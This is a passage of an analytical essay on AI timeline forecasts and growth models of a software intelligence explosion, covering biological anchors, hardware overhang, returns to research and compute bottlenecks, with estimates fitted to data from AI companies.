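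The anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but at the faster rate they all fall within about 12 years. The date therefore depends heavily on the growth rate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending, which determine that rate.

### How the forecasts have turned out

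| Forecast | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec: supercomputers pass 10^14 by about 2008 | Correct: IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 that year |
| Moravec: home computers reach 10^14 before 2030 | On course |
| Moravec: components based on quantum interference begin to take over chips within about a decade | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: supercomputers reach 10^16 by 2010 | About a year late: Fujitsu's K computer did so in 2011 |
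| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10^16 by about 2020 | Wrong by a factor of about 1,000 |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes for human by 2029 | Not yet due |
| Cotra: growth in spending and fall in compute prices | Close |
| Cotra: algorithmic efficiency improves about 30% a year | Wrong: about 200% a year |

Carlsmith reports that a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second, so $1,000 bought about 10^13. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card released in 2025 at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13, a little over half of Moravec's target. Moravec's "instructions" are not quite the same unit as FLOP, but his hardware forecast looks good. Kurzweil's forecast failed mainly because his target was a hundred times higher and he expected prices to fall faster.

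A home computer with nearly the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain still does not behave like a person. The most capable AI runs in data centers full of expensive chips, although Moravec argued that nobody would use such costly machines for this purpose. In making that argument, he did not account for how cheaply software can be copied, which lets one expensive training run serve millions of users. He had described this arrangement himself, with supercomputers at the factory training programs for large numbers of robots, but he based his forecast date only on the computer inside each robot.

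Training compute also allows a partial test of Cotra's anchors. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 500 times the compute of a human lifetime. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP. This is above the median for the lifetime anchor, yet nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. Cotra's 5% weight for that anchor looks about right. Training runs have not yet reached the other anchors' medians, so it is too early to tell whether any of them is correct.

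Alexander considers the shortest neural network anchor ruled out as well. He cites measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete. By February 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, but they had not reached human level in general. However, METR measures the length of completed tasks, while Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a model gets in training. A model trained on short tasks may learn to do long ones, so the shortest anchor is still possible.

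Cotra's error in forecasting algorithmic progress had a large effect on her predicted date. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2019, then assumed a slower rate than it found. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got a forecast of 2030, which shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs.

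### Whether compute helps to find the program

An obvious objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as fast as the brain does nothing useful without the right program. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the objection further in a 2021 essay on biological anchors, arguing that AI systems use compute so differently from brains that biological figures are of very little use for estimating how much AI needs. Alexander also reads him as expecting a new approach to AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent, much as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could in 1920.

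In Alexander's view, no such break had occurred by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's because, if existing methods were slow to produce results, people would find others first. Existing methods produced results sooner than Cotra expected, so Yudkowsky may have been right that Cotra's date was too late, but for a different reason.

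Moravec replied to the objection by arguing that programs improve when researchers get faster machines. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990 their computing power doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognize speech. Software that read printed letters at first relied on features that programmers designed by hand. Once computers were about ten times faster, programs could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

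Machine learning strengthens this reply. Carlsmith notes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Epoch AI adds that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Cotra's evolution anchor is the extreme case, in which a search as large as animal evolution might find intelligence with little human insight. That search would take about 200 trillion times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

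In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks Moravec whether the typical researcher's computer drives progress. If it does, the field should fire most of its researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. This history cannot rule that out, because funding and the number of research groups changed along with the machines.

On Alexander's figures, physical compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so better methods account for nearly half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The figures do not show how many of those methods depended on the extra chips, so they do not settle the matter either.

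*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. Epoch AI treats the date the method produces as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is a brute-force approach and a better idea could only bring the date forward. But the bound holds only if compute keeps growing as assumed and at least one of the anchors is high enough.

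### Hardware overhang

If the software for AI arrives later than the hardware, computing power will keep growing while researchers look for the software. A page from the Foresight Institute contrasts AI that arrives gradually, as processing power allows, with the discovery of a "secret sauce" when the power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. Writers on AI call that unused capacity a hardware overhang.

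A delay makes the jump larger. If the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the missing program arrives five years late, about a hundred times as many copies can run on the day it appears. In this case hardware has little effect on when the breakthrough happens but a large effect on what follows. The size of the jump also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, could run 400 programs that each need 10^15, but could not run one that needs 10^21.

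So far, software has not lagged in this way. Companies have put new chips to use quickly, and AI has improved as the chips arrived, which is closer to the gradual case. However, training creates an overhang even when software keeps pace with hardware, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. If xAI had spread Grok 4's training over 100 days, the chips would have averaged about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The same chips could run nearly 60,000 copies of a program that needs 10^15 FLOP per second. The first company to train a human-level model could therefore have a large artificial workforce almost immediately, without buying more chips.

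## Growth models in which the hardware is fixed

Growth models can show what would have to be true for a software intelligence explosion to occur, since the historical series contain no example of one. Most of these models begin when AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers, and assume that the number of chips stays constant from then on.

### How research effort becomes better software

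The models start from an equation that the economist Chad Jones published in 1995. The rate of improvement depends on how much research people do and on how advanced the technology already is:

A′ = a · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in these models means the efficiency of AI software, and A′ is the rate at which it improves. L is research effort and a is a constant. If research effort is constant, this equation reduces to the simpler X′ = g · X^φ, where φ = 1 − β.

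The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Research teams working at the same time will try some of the same ideas, so doubling the effort usually less than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 52% faster.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, a · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency takes a team of constant size about 19% longer than the one before.

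As in chip research, steady growth therefore needs a growing research effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about a third more researchers than the last, so research effort doubles once for every 2.4 doublings of efficiency. The figure of 2.4 is λ ÷ β, the returns to software research, r.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI systems now supply all the research effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, each automated researcher needs half as many chips, so a fixed stock of chips C can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then L = C · A, and the equation becomes

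A′ = a · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is constant, growth speeds up only if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With the values above, this ratio is about 78%, so efficiency would reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this feedback loop to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Moravec's later work.

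Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. The next doubling comes sooner than the first if it takes fewer than four papers.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months for each doubling | r |
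|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 ... | 2, 3, 4.5 ... | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 ... | 2, 2, 2 ... | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1 ... | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, though, the number of AIs grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes only 0.75 times as long as the one before. The first takes 2 months, so infinitely many doublings take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

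In this example, the number of researchers explodes, but they never get any cleverer. Ord therefore calls it an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But efficiency does not automatically produce intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. To account for this, Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. This makes the two kinds of progress comparable in theory, but nobody has a good way to measure how large a gain in capability is equivalent to a doubling of copies.

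The models also include no research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds such tasks, and their share shrinks as AI improves. Because the tasks are complements, abundant AI labor cannot fully make up for the ones that people still have to do. Making AI cheaper to run and widening the range of tasks it can do therefore have separate effects in this model, and both help determine whether the loop accelerates.

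### How large r might be

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared growth in AI software efficiency with growth in the human research effort behind it. Their best data, from Epoch AI, cover image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then allowed up to a factor of two for improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gave a range of about 1 to 4 for r.

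All these figures come from years in which researchers kept getting more hardware, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. More hardware also kept making larger models possible, and nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements at each new size. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, and their adjustments are larger than the distance from its middle to the threshold. Their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" therefore rests more on judgment than on measurement.

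Progress could be fast even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, and progress continues to slow after that. They guess that AI now improves at roughly this pace from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

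### The length of a training run

New algorithms do not help an automated researcher until somebody has trained a model that uses them, and training a frontier model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

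This reply is reasonable if the question is whether progress could accelerate, but much weaker if the question is whether capability could become infinite. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to a successor that can itself do research. If that time can never fall below a week, there are at most about 52 generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date, however large the gains are. Capability could become infinite only if generation times shrank rapidly toward zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

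The smooth equation for A′ leaves out this limit because improvements feed back instantly in it. Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential, since each generation may bring more doublings than the last. Training time is therefore a strong argument against a singularity in the strictest sense, but not against several years of very rapid progress.

### Experiments as a second input

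The equations so far leave out experimental compute, which a fixed stock of chips limits. Economists usually model such a bottleneck with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is research output, which replaces L in the law of motion. K is experimental compute, L is now the labor of human or artificial researchers, γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor.

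When σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, research output is 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). If both inputs are 1, output is also 1. With compute held at 1, raising labor to 9 raises output to 1.8, and raising it to 99 raises output to 1.98. No number of researchers could raise output above 2.

Output approaches a ceiling in the same way whenever σ is below 1. The exponent ρ is then negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and only the compute term remains. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output.

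| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough that the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r is multiplied by labor's share of the work, so the condition becomes (1 − γ) · r > 1. With equal weights on labor and compute, an r of 2.4 falls to 1.2. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts r to about a third and brings all their estimates below 1.

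If σ is below 1, research output rises only to a ceiling. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, however large r is. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an intelligence explosion.

### Replies to the compute objection

Epoch AI had used this formula to argue that compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. It took a σ of about 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He reports that economic estimates of σ run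 from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speedup to a maximum of between roughly 2 and 100 times, but he doubts that these estimates apply to AI research.

One of his arguments is that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. This doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, so research output doubles whatever σ is. The ceiling disappears and the condition goes back to r > 1. The mathematics is sound, so the argument succeeds if experiments on models of the same capability stay equally informative. That is much less certain when the models a company wants to improve keep getting more capable.

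Davidson also expects small experiments to replace large ones. There is some precedent for this, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If research compute equals training compute, a company can run one experiment at full scale or a thousand at a thousandth of the scale. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. It multiplies the number of experiments once, and after that the number is constant again. To remove the ceiling, experiments would have to keep getting smaller relative to the models they inform. Predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is also a different task from finding out which new methods will work there.

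Economists have typically estimated σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would raise labor by many orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem, partly because the formula itself may fail so far from the data. With equal weights, doubling labor raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 40% if it is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. The last two would be hard to tell apart in messy data, yet a σ of 0.83 limits output to 32 times its starting level, while a σ of 1 implies no ceiling. This uncertainty weakens the case for assuming a σ of 1 as much as the case for a low ceiling.

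Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks, for instance by moving to methods that need few large experiments. He adds that the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress six times as fast as one whose researchers were all average. These are plausible reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing, but they don't establish how much higher.

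Davidson bases his estimate of σ partly on intuition. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute limits progress little at first but could limit it severely once AI labor is 100,000 times the human contribution. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He acknowledges that a skeptic can accept a lower maximum speed. No experiment has yet ruled that out.

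### Simulations of a software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden went on to ask how dramatic an explosion might be. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, after which compute stays constant. They set σ to 1 and ran many simulations, varying four uncertain quantities.

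| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, after allowing for labor's share of the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software reaches its limit. An explosion therefore always ends, and the question is how much progress happens before it does.

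| AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

These are years of total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute, so achieving three years of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If software progress ran at a constant pace, a sixfold speed-up would produce three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20-fold speed-up would produce ten. Davidson and Houlden's assumptions give a 60% chance of an initial speed-up above six and a 17% chance of one above 20. These probabilities almost exactly match their simulated results for three and ten years of progress, although the constant-pace calculation includes no acceleration.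 The feedback loop matters more over four months, where a constant pace would give only a 21% chance of three years' progress and no chance of ten.

The initial speed-up is a rough guess. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple growth model mostly suggested a factor of 10 to 28, and Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight to be cautious. But their simple model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, to 1. If σ were 0.67, research output could never rise more than fourfold, and even the three-year result would be impossible. They also assume that 900 times as much research labor is useful almost at once.

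That may be too generous, because λ reduces the benefit of extra researchers without capping it. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. But many experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can achieve at any moment. This equation is more realistic in that respect, but harder to estimate from data.

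Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition. They doubled it for gains in capability and raised it to 4 for improvements after training. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would be fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give about 0.6, and progress slows from the start.

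Even an r of 1.2 produces only gentle acceleration. With their median values, each software doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the one before, so if r stayed constant, it would take about 20 doublings for the pace to double. But r falls, and at the median, progress starts to slow once training has become a few orders of magnitude more efficient.

The distance to the limits of software is perhaps the least certain number of all. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 FLOP to train, 10,000 times what a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They guess that the best possible methods could be 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning. This assumption matters most for the ten-year result, because software close to its limit has no room for ten years of progress.

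Other changes made less difference. Adding time to retrain each new model hardly altered the results. Starting earlier, with AI gradually taking over the research, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. However, that version also used more favorable values for r and for the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers.

### Experiments at the frontier

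The strongest reason to expect a ceiling is that some experiments may be useful only if they are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A method can work well in a small model and fail in a large one, or help only above a certain size.

Whitfill and Wu therefore count the experiments a company can run near the frontier. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by the training compute of its largest model. Better algorithms do not change this ratio. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments, each using 1% of the compute that goes into its largest model. If algorithms become 100 times as efficient, it can repeat its old experiments 100 times as often. But it also uses the better algorithms in its largest model, which is now far more capable. An experiment with 1% of that model's compute takes as many chips as before, so the company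 can still run only ten.

If σ is below 1, the ceiling then applies in full again. Billions of automated researchers could choose the ten experiments more wisely, find the bugs beforehand and learn more from the results. Once those gains were used up, progress would depend on ten experiments at a time, and it would slow as ideas got harder to find. The software loop could keep accelerating only if σ between labor and these experiments were at least 1. Estimates from company data, covered in the next section, fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on whether they count compute or frontier experiments.

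A company could avoid the problem for a while by keeping its largest model at the same capability and training it with less and less compute. Each frontier experiment would then need less compute. But the company would go without more capable models in the meantime, and greater intelligence is one of the main reasons to expect AIs that do research to speed up progress.

Forethought's main reply to the frontier argument is that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so at recent growth rates the number of possible frontier experiments falls by about a third each year. This is good evidence that a shortage of such experiments does not stop progress outright. It is weaker evidence about σ, because the number of researchers was growing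 at the same time and may have made up for the shortage. The leading companies may also have taken a larger share of the world's chips, in which case their own supply of frontier experiments fell less or not at all.

METR (2026) names a shortage of experiments as one of several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Researchers can test directly whether algorithms that succeed in small models keep their advantage in large ones.

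Even a hard ceiling on research output could allow what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose σ is 0.83 and unlimited AI labor immediately raises research output to its ceiling of 32. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, software would then improve eight times as fast as before. Its efficiency would have to rise about 4,000-fold before the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed improvement to its original pace. With σ at 0.67, the rise would be only about 28-fold.

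## Estimates fitted to data from AI companies

Much of the argument over a software intelligence explosion depends on two numbers: r, the returns to software research, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Economists have recently tried to estimate these numbers, or quantities close to them, from data on AI companies. The data are limited because the companies publish little about how they divide their chips and staff. Earlier work on r had to use data on other kinds of software.

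### Estimates of r from chess and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating r. The simplest divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2. This is only a rough guide, so the other methods fit the Jones equation to the data, and the more elaborate ones allow for random ups and downs. Progress can be very uneven. For example, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

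For computer chess, r is about 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12 from statistical error alone. It may be higher in other fields. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25, taken from the same study, as typical of several kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares published estimates and also lists Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

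Such ranges understate the uncertainty, because it is unclear what to count as research effort. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone researching game-playing software. A small, new group usually grows faster than a broad one, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains software progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly points out that counting only an AI company's own staff and chips leaves out the academic research it draws on.

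### Whether compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They assembled 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Only DeepMind's data go back to 2014, and the data for Anthropic and DeepSeek cover just the last few years.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when it gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals how easily one input replaces the other. In symbols,

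ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times as cheap relative to labor. If companies respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1 and the split of spending between chips and wages stays the same. If they use more than that, σ is above 1.

The prices come from cloud rental rates, and the wages come from company accounts, job postings and salary websites. The headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. The research compute series is the weakest because hardly any data exist. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

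This method gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labor are strong substitutes and a shortage of chips would not cap research output.

A second version replaces compute with frontier experiments (research compute divided by training compute). This adds training compute to the equation, and σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ has no meaning in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

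The ranges below extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate. The standard errors are those Whitfill and Wu report from simulations that allow for flaws in the data.

| Data used | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (1.3 to 3.9) | −0.10 (−0.9 to 0.7) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.2 to 2.7) | −0.77 (−1.9 to 0.3) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (1.8 to 3.5) | −0.13 (−0.9 to 0.7) |
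| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.7 to 3.9) | −0.01 (−0.8 to 0.8) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.7 to 1.1) | −0.13 (−0.4 to 0.2) |

Counting frontier experiments instead of raw compute moves the estimate of σ from above 1 to below 1, because compute gets cheaper while each frontier experiment gets more expensive. Suppose that wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times as cheap, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute both grow a thousandfold. Compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative price, so σ is 2. But a frontier experiment now needs a thousand times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company can run only as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. A tenfold fall in response to a 100-fold rise in price gives a σ of 0.5.

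In both cases, the company spends ten times as much on compute for every dollar of wages. If the input is compute, the company took advantage of a low price. If the input is frontier experiments, it paid more for something that had become more expensive, which suggests that it had no good substitute.

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the second version. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, but it does. However, research compute in these data is calculated as a third of training compute, so holding training compute constant leaves only headcount to explain. The near-zero estimate therefore means that, among company-years with the same training compute, differences in the price of compute relative to wages were associated with little difference in the number of employees, which is weak evidence that researchers cannot do without large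 experiments.

The first version's estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value would limit research output to about 300 times its starting level. Three of the five ranges for compute include values below 1.

The ratio of one to three may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of both estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could then be "badly wrong", because assuming a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

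### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask how strongly the feedback loop operates at present, and break it into three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. With compute and human labor fixed, AI progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

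The return to research, which is much like r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes staff, experimental compute and inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. They have no figures for how companies divide their research spending among the inputs, but the division has little effect on the estimate because staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold.

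They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their formula. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect.

With these values, progress speeds up if each point gained on the index raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Gaining a point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. That gain makes further ideas harder to find, and with a return of 1, achieving the next 15% at the same pace takes about 15% more effort.

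To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a strength of about 0.56, below the required 1.

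Even 9% may be too high. The surveyed engineers were judging their own productivity, and research output does not necessarily rise as much as an engineer's speed. METR (2026) models code and other research work as separate inputs, and finds that doubling code output alone barely increases research output if the two are strong complements. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job takes 62.5% as long, so output rises by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per index point. The figure is lower still because labor is only part of the research budget.

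However, 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero since February 2025, the latest points would be worth about 17% each, and the condition would already hold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose".

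### How the threshold depends on algorithmic progress

The result is also sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training. For all stages together, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5-fold growth a year and another of tenfold. They do not calculate the results for these estimates, so the table applies their formula to them, keeping research effort growing threefold a year and the 6.5 unchanged.

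| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Index points per year from better algorithms | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.00 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 8.1 | 13% |
| 7 times | 1.77 | 12.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 15.0 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold is about 7%. The estimated 9% exceeds it, so the same model would imply that self-sustaining acceleration is under way. The conclusion changes at about sevenfold growth.

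But the tenfold figure fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. It implies that better algorithms alone add 15 index points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add another nine or ten. Anthropic's models gained only 16 points from both sources in more than a year. Either algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold at Anthropic, or each gain in efficiency raises the index by less than the formula assumes. Either explanation would move the threshold back toward 15%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants rose 100-fold in six months.

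Another way to estimate the uncertain middle link is through the value of running more copies of an AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data implying that one index point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. The effect on total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. For the effect to reach 15%, inference would need to make up about half of research spending at the high end of the range, and slightly more than all of it at the low end. The actual share is not public, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small. This calculation, which they do not carry out, makes a 15% effect look less likely than the engineers' survey does.

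In the model, the acceleration can also stay narrow or end soon. Suppose training an AI system takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. Similarly, AI systems might become excellent at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve much less at work that is harder to judge.

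In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that better algorithms help only when training compute also grows. They cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale. In the extreme version of this model, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until the company gets more chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept making those runs larger. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work at a constant scale, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

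### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

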